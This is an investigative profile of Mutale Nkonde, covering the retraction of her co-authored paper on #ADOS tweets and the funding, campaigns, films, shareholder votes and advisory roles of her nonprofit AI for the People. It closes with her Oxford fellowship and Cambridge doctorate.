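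The claim about Boseman was less accurate. The authors had pointed to the low number of #ADOS tweets on August 28, 2020, the day he died, but his death wasn't announced on his account until 10pm Eastern Time. On August 29, Desmarais found terms related to Boseman in about 5% of the tweets in the broader sample and 4% in the original one, which he considered a high proportion for one person.

Desmarais did not judge the authors' readings of individual tweets, which he said were largely outside his expertise. If he had reviewed the paper before publication, he would have advised them to drop the quantitative analysis and concentrate on the tweets by ADOS leaders. His review is milder than the journal's account of it. The journal said in its retraction note that the external review found the study "failed to meet professional standards of validity and reliability", but Desmarais did not use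 that phrase.

The journal retracted the paper on December 20, 2021, because some of its main conclusions were not reliable or valid. It said the authors had conceded several of the defects the reviewers identified. It also called this a failure of its editorial process and promised to examine its procedures.

Five days earlier, Nkonde had asked the journal to reconsider, speaking only for herself. She argued that the journal shared responsibility for any mistakes because the paper had passed six months of peer review. She said the authors had promptly answered the journal's questions in September, then heard nothing until December, when it told them of the retraction without giving them a full chance to correct the paper. She believed the journal had given in to a coordinated and racist campaign, and that this would endanger the careers of Black scholars who studied difficult subjects.

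She was right that the journal shared the blame, as it admitted. Her claim about the six months is harder to accept, because the data ran to September 30, 2020 and the paper came out less than four months later, though she may have been counting an earlier draft. Her complaint about corrections has some merit, since Desmarais had outlined a version that he thought worth pursuing. But that version would have dropped the claims about COVID-19 and Boseman, and with them much of the evidence that ADOS was insincere, which would have made it close to a new paper.

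There is some evidence that outside pressure played a part. Semafor's *Inside Harvard’s misinformation meltdown* (2023) reported that Nkonde's allies blamed Joan Donovan, a well-known misinformation researcher at the Kennedy School who did not oversee the journal. Donovan said that the journal's top academic sponsor and Harvard's Office of General Counsel had led the retraction. The lawyers' involvement suggests that the university was worried about a lawsuit. Carnell and Moore did sue Harvard, MoveOn and the authors for defamation in July 2022. They settled in May 2023, according to an editor's note in The College Fix's *Harvard ‘misinformation’ journal sued for defamation, false statements*. Still, fear of a lawsuit would not affect Desmarais's counts of tweets about COVID-19 and Boseman, which used the authors' own data.

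Nkonde's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute attributes the retraction to an online harassment campaign by a far-right group, without mentioning the reviews or the defects that the authors conceded. "Far right" is also an odd description if it refers to ADOS, a movement that demands reparations for slavery and encouraged its supporters to vote for Democrats in most races. Critics do, however, have good reason to call its views on immigration nativist. Nkonde may well have suffered serious harassment, and at the time she described an ADOS-led "Twitter storm" against the Kennedy School. But the journal's account of the retraction is more convincing, because Desmarais published his figures and explained how he reached them.

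## What has AI for the People done, and what posts has she held since founding it?

AI for the People is a small Brooklyn nonprofit that Nkonde founded to change how the public thinks about race and technology. It has run an online election campaign, made films and advised officials and investors, and in 2025 it took up shareholder activism. Tax records document its funding fairly well, but there is much less evidence about what its projects achieved.

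### Founding

Nkonde told Congress in 2022 that she had founded AI for the People in 2019. A profile of her by Trellis, a sustainability news and events company, dates the founding to March 2020. That is also when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised the group as tax-exempt, according to *AI for the People Inc*, a third-party copy of US tax records. An organisation has to exist before it can apply for tax exemption, so she probably set it up in late 2019 and received the exemption the following March.

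Nkonde says she turned to storytelling after Clarke's three bills stalled, which roughly fits these dates. But that Congress still had a year left at the end of 2019, so she must have concluded that the bills needed public pressure well before they expired.

Some later profiles probably credit AI for the People with work that Nkonde did before the nonprofit existed. The Oxford Internet Institute says the organisation "launched by leading the advocacy" for the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and Hope Global Forums, a conference on economic opportunity, also credits it with that work, but the bill dates from April 2019.

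### Funding and size

The tax listing includes a Form 1023-EZ, the short application for groups that expect to take in no more than $50,000 a year, so Nkonde seems to have planned a small organisation. But by 2022 its annual revenue had reached $934,125, and it ended that year with assets of $289,411.

The main source on its funders is *Ai for the People Inc*, a profile that the fundraising software company Grantable compiled from tax filings. It lists 19 grants from nine funders between 2020 and 2024, worth $2.43 million in total. Annual funding rose from $90,000 in 2020 to $775,000 in 2023, then fell to $675,000 in 2024. The MacArthur Foundation gave the most ($570,000), followed by Craigslist founder Craig Newmark's foundation ($450,000) and the Surdna Foundation ($400,000). The Ford Foundation and the Mitchell Kapor Foundation gave $300,000 each. MoveOn, which had provided the Twitter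 data for Nkonde's retracted paper on ADOS, gave $15,000 through its Civic Action arm in 2020.

These records are incomplete. The grants that Grantable lists for 2022 total $465,000, about half of the organisation's revenue that year. The rest may have come from consulting fees, individual donors or funders missing from the database, or the organisation may have recorded some grants in a different year from the foundations that paid them.

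The grants also show little about how the organisation spent the money. More than three-quarters of it was general support, which a nonprofit can use as it likes. MacArthur's first grant, $20,000 in 2020, was instead for a survey of organisations working on AI's effects on communities of colour. Kapor gave $300,000 for an "actionable AI project", a description too vague to show what the foundation was paying for.

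*Ai for the People Inc*, a page on Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, reports no diversion of assets and a proper record-keeping policy. But the organisation got no credit for its financial statements or for posting its tax form on its website. None of these listings gives the number of staff, but with revenue below $1 million the organisation can't have had many, especially if it was also paying for films.

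### A changing purpose

AI for the People's early mission statement described it as a "nonprofit creative agency" that would use journalism, television, music and film to show people how technology could be anti-racist. This approach suited Nkonde, a former television producer. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, which made her a finalist for a fellowship in 2021, called it "entertainment education", which means putting a social message into something people would watch anyway. For example, a soap opera might have a character who keeps being turned down for jobs by a biased hiring program, and viewers would learn from her story how such programs work.

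The foundation described two programmes. One dealt with government surveillance, such as police use of face recognition, fingerprinting by immigration officers and the FBI's use of location data. The other analysed social media to find disinformation and reduce the number of people who engaged with it.

Nkonde's profile at the Berkman Klein Center, which seems to date from 2020–21, gives a very different goal: to end the under-representation of Black professionals in American technology by 2030. The organisation would recruit and train people from under-represented groups, commission research, and work with journalists and artists to challenge the idea that technology is neutral. The goal was extremely ambitious, since Nkonde's 2019 report had put Facebook's workforce at 2% Black, and that company alone would have had to raise the share roughly sixfold to match the US population.

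The closest thing to a recruitment programme in the later accounts is a set of partnerships with historically Black colleges and universities. According to the Oxford profile, these began in 2022 and were meant to diversify the field of AI ethics, which is much smaller than the technology industry. The profile does not give the number of students who took part. More recent profiles omit the 2030 target.

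By 2024 the Trellis and Hope Global Forums profiles described AI for the People as a "public sector Responsible AI Team". At a technology company, a responsible AI team examines products for problems such as bias before release. AI for the People isn't part of any government, so "public sector" probably means that it offers similar advice to public bodies.

It also advised investors. According to the business magazine Worth, its clients included limited partners, the institutions and wealthy people who put money into venture capital funds. If a large pension fund refused to invest with venture capitalists who ignored bias, start-ups would have a reason to test their products for bias even if Congress passed no law requiring it. Worth does not name any investors who took the advice.

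Politics may explain much of this. Nkonde turned to cultural work when Clarke's bills were stuck, went back to policy when Congress took up AI again in 2022 and 2023, and turned to shareholders after Donald Trump, whose administration opposed strict AI regulation, returned to office. But these phases overlapped, as she was testifying to Congress in the same months that she was finding an audience for a film.

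### The 2020 election campaign

Trump's campaign reportedly used Facebook advertisements to discourage Black people from voting in the 2016 presidential election. Nkonde expected similar tactics in 2020, so AI for the People ran #VoteDownCOVID, an online campaign that encouraged Black people to vote. #VoteDownCOVID seems to be the campaign among Black voters in Philadelphia that she and her co-authors mentioned in their paper on ADOS. The Council on Foundations, an association of grantmakers, describes the paper's computational analysis as the research behind an "online intervention" against disinformation in the 2020 election.

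The campaign used these findings before the paper came out, so other researchers had no chance to check them first. The retraction weakens the paper's account of ADOS more than it weakens the case for the campaign, since there were good reasons to encourage Black people to vote during the pandemic whether or not ADOS was sincere.

AI for the People has claimed that #VoteDownCOVID attracted more engagement (normally likes, replies and shares) than the "no vote" campaign it opposed, but there is no published explanation of how it measured this. A fair comparison would have to cover the same platforms and dates, define which posts belonged to each side, and separate paid advertising from posts that spread on their own. Even then, it would not show that anyone voted who would not otherwise have done so, because many people who share a message about voting were going to vote anyway.

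### The Emmy and the films

Nkonde first tried to tell the public about face recognition through television with a news segment on shareholder activism, which she has said won a New York Emmy in 2021. These are regional awards for local television, not national Emmys. The only obvious match among the winners in NY NATAS's *The National Academy of Television Arts & Sciences, New York Chapter Announces* (2021) is "Eyes on You: Nuns are Keeping Facial Recognition Companies in Check", which won the prize for short technology programmes. NET-TV, a Catholic station in Brooklyn, broadcast it in February 2020.

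The award credits two executives, a photojournalist, an editor and the reporter Tamara Laine, but not Nkonde. She may have suggested the story, advised the reporter or appeared in it, and she could fairly say she contributed to an Emmy-winning segment. But the biography for her 2022 testimony calls her an "Emmy award winning journalist", which is misleading unless she had a credit on another winning programme.

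AI for the People also co-produced a film with Amnesty International for Ban the Scan, a campaign against face recognition. Nkonde's next film, *Blackness Unbound*, was about racism in technology and Afrofuturism, a movement in art and fiction that imagines Black people's futures, often through science fiction. By early 2022 she had submitted it to the Smithsonian's air and space museum and had a place in the HBO shorts category at that summer's Martha's Vineyard African American Film Festival. No audience figures are available for either film, and there is no evidence that they changed anyone's mind about the technology.

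### Shareholder votes at Microsoft and Apple

In 2025 AI for the People used the nuns' method, the shareholder proposal. Anyone who owns enough stock in a listed American company can ask it to put a proposal to its shareholders. That year, a shareholder needed $2,000 of shares if they had held them for three years, or $25,000 if they had held them for only one. The company could ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to let it leave the proposal out. Otherwise it printed the proposal in its annual meeting documents, usually with the board's advice to vote against it. Each share normally carries one vote, and most investors vote in advance by proxy, authorising someone to cast their votes at the meeting.

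Most of these proposals are only requests, and a board can ignore one even if it passes, but they can still have an effect. If a quarter of the votes go against the board, some of its largest investors are probably unhappy. Companies also sometimes agree to part of a proposal if its sponsors withdraw it.

A Salzburg Global profile describes AI for the People as voting on proposals at large AI developers, but not as filing any. It lists a vote for Microsoft to research misinformation and disinformation in its generative AI models among the group's "earliest victories". The date of the vote is uncertain, but it was most likely December 2024, because Microsoft holds its annual meetings in December and the passage was probably written before June 2025, as the profile treats a UNESCO meeting that month as still to come. At the December 2024 meeting, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal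 for a report on AI misinformation, as they had a year earlier. If this was the vote, AI for the People supported a proposal that lost.

Salzburg Global also mentions a vote for Apple to protect its diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. In February 2025 a conservative think tank asked Apple to consider abolishing them, and about 97% of the votes went against the proposal. AI for the People was on the winning side this time, but Apple's board also opposed the proposal, which would have failed without AI for the People's involvement.

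The group's votes could hardly matter at companies of this size. If it had spent all its 2022 assets on Microsoft shares in early 2025, when Microsoft was worth about $3 trillion, it would have owned about one ten-millionth of the company. A small shareholder can influence a company mainly by filing a proposal that larger investors support, or by persuading them to back someone else's. The group's work with limited partners may have given Nkonde useful contacts for this, but no available account shows her persuading a major investor.

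### TikTok's content advisory council

Nkonde joined TikTok's US content advisory council in 2020. Her profiles also call it the "Content Moderation Board", which overstates its power, since TikTok still made the decisions. Pappas (2020) explained in *Introducing the TikTok Content Advisory Council* that the company wanted outside experts to give "unvarnished views" on its policies and to meet its American executives.

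The council began in March 2020 with seven members, and Pappas, then TikTok's US general manager, expected it to grow to about a dozen. Nkonde was not among the first seven, so she must have joined later that year. The founding members included Hany Farid, an expert on detecting manipulated images, and Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank behind the centre that had published Joshua New's criticism of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The first meeting was to cover misinformation and election interference, which were also Nkonde's main interests at the time.

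TikTok has not published what each member advised, so her influence there is impossible to judge. The post let her see the problem from inside a platform, but it also put her in the awkward position of advising a company whose recommendation system was the kind of technology she wanted the government to regulate. Many critics of technology companies accept such posts because they have few other ways to see how decisions are made.

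Salzburg Global's profile, last updated in February 2026, describes her as working with six other experts on the council over the previous five years. Her position since then is unclear. A new American joint venture took over TikTok's US operations under a 2025 order by Trump. The venture now makes the final decisions on safety policies and moderation, according to Silver Lake, an investment firm involved in it. The old council could continue to advise the new owners, but they have no obligation to keep it.

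### The UN, the White House and Oxford

According to the Oxford profile, AI for the People began working with the United Nations in 2020, when it joined a roundtable on AI, and was invited in 2023 to "start providing input" to the UN Business and Technology Project. This is probably the UN human rights office's B-Tech Project, which deals with technology companies and human rights. Worth describes the organisation as an adviser to the project, and Salzburg Global says it provides "consultation services". The Oxford profile's description is the safest, since many organisations can give input to a UN project without having a formal role in it.

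Salzburg Global lists the Biden administration among those that AI for the People had advised. Trellis reports, more specifically, that Nkonde took part in a 2024 White House roundtable on equity in technology policy, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists and the Kapor Foundation, one of her funders. Salzburg Global may be referring only to this event. Nkonde also planned to attend a meeting of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in Paris in June 2025 on how social media algorithms affect Black people's access to democracy. There is no known record of her contribution.

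In October 2023 she became a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of Oxford University that studies how digital technology affects society. The institute lists her interests as AI, ethics and critical approaches, but doesn't mention a specific project. She is also a fellow of Salzburg Global, a title for people who have taken part in its programmes.

### The Cambridge doctorate

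Nkonde was still finishing her master's degree at Columbia when she became a fellow at Oxford, according to Worth. She then started a PhD at Cambridge in digital humanities, the use of computers to study culture and texts. Trellis, in a profile that seems to date from 2024, gives her topic as how policies governing the design of large language models affect Black people's lives. Salzburg Global, in a later profile, describes her research as a study of how far-right narratives move from white to Black communities around the world. She most likely changed her topic, as doctoral students often do in their first year or two.

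The second topic is closer to the retracted paper, though Salzburg Global traces it to her work at TikTok. It is also hard to study. Suppose a claim that immigrants are taking Black people's jobs appears on white nationalist forums in March and in Black Facebook groups in May. The Facebook groups may have picked it up from the forums, but both may have heard it from a politician, or Black workers may have reached the same view from their own experience, as some did long before social media. To show that the narrative had moved from one community to the other, Nkonde would need to trace particular posts, phrases or accounts between them, and to use a broader sample than her ADOS paper did.

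In February 2026 she was still a doctoral candidate and running AI for the People. Grantable's list of the organisation's grants ends in 2024, partly because tax filings appear late, so it is unclear how much money the group now has.
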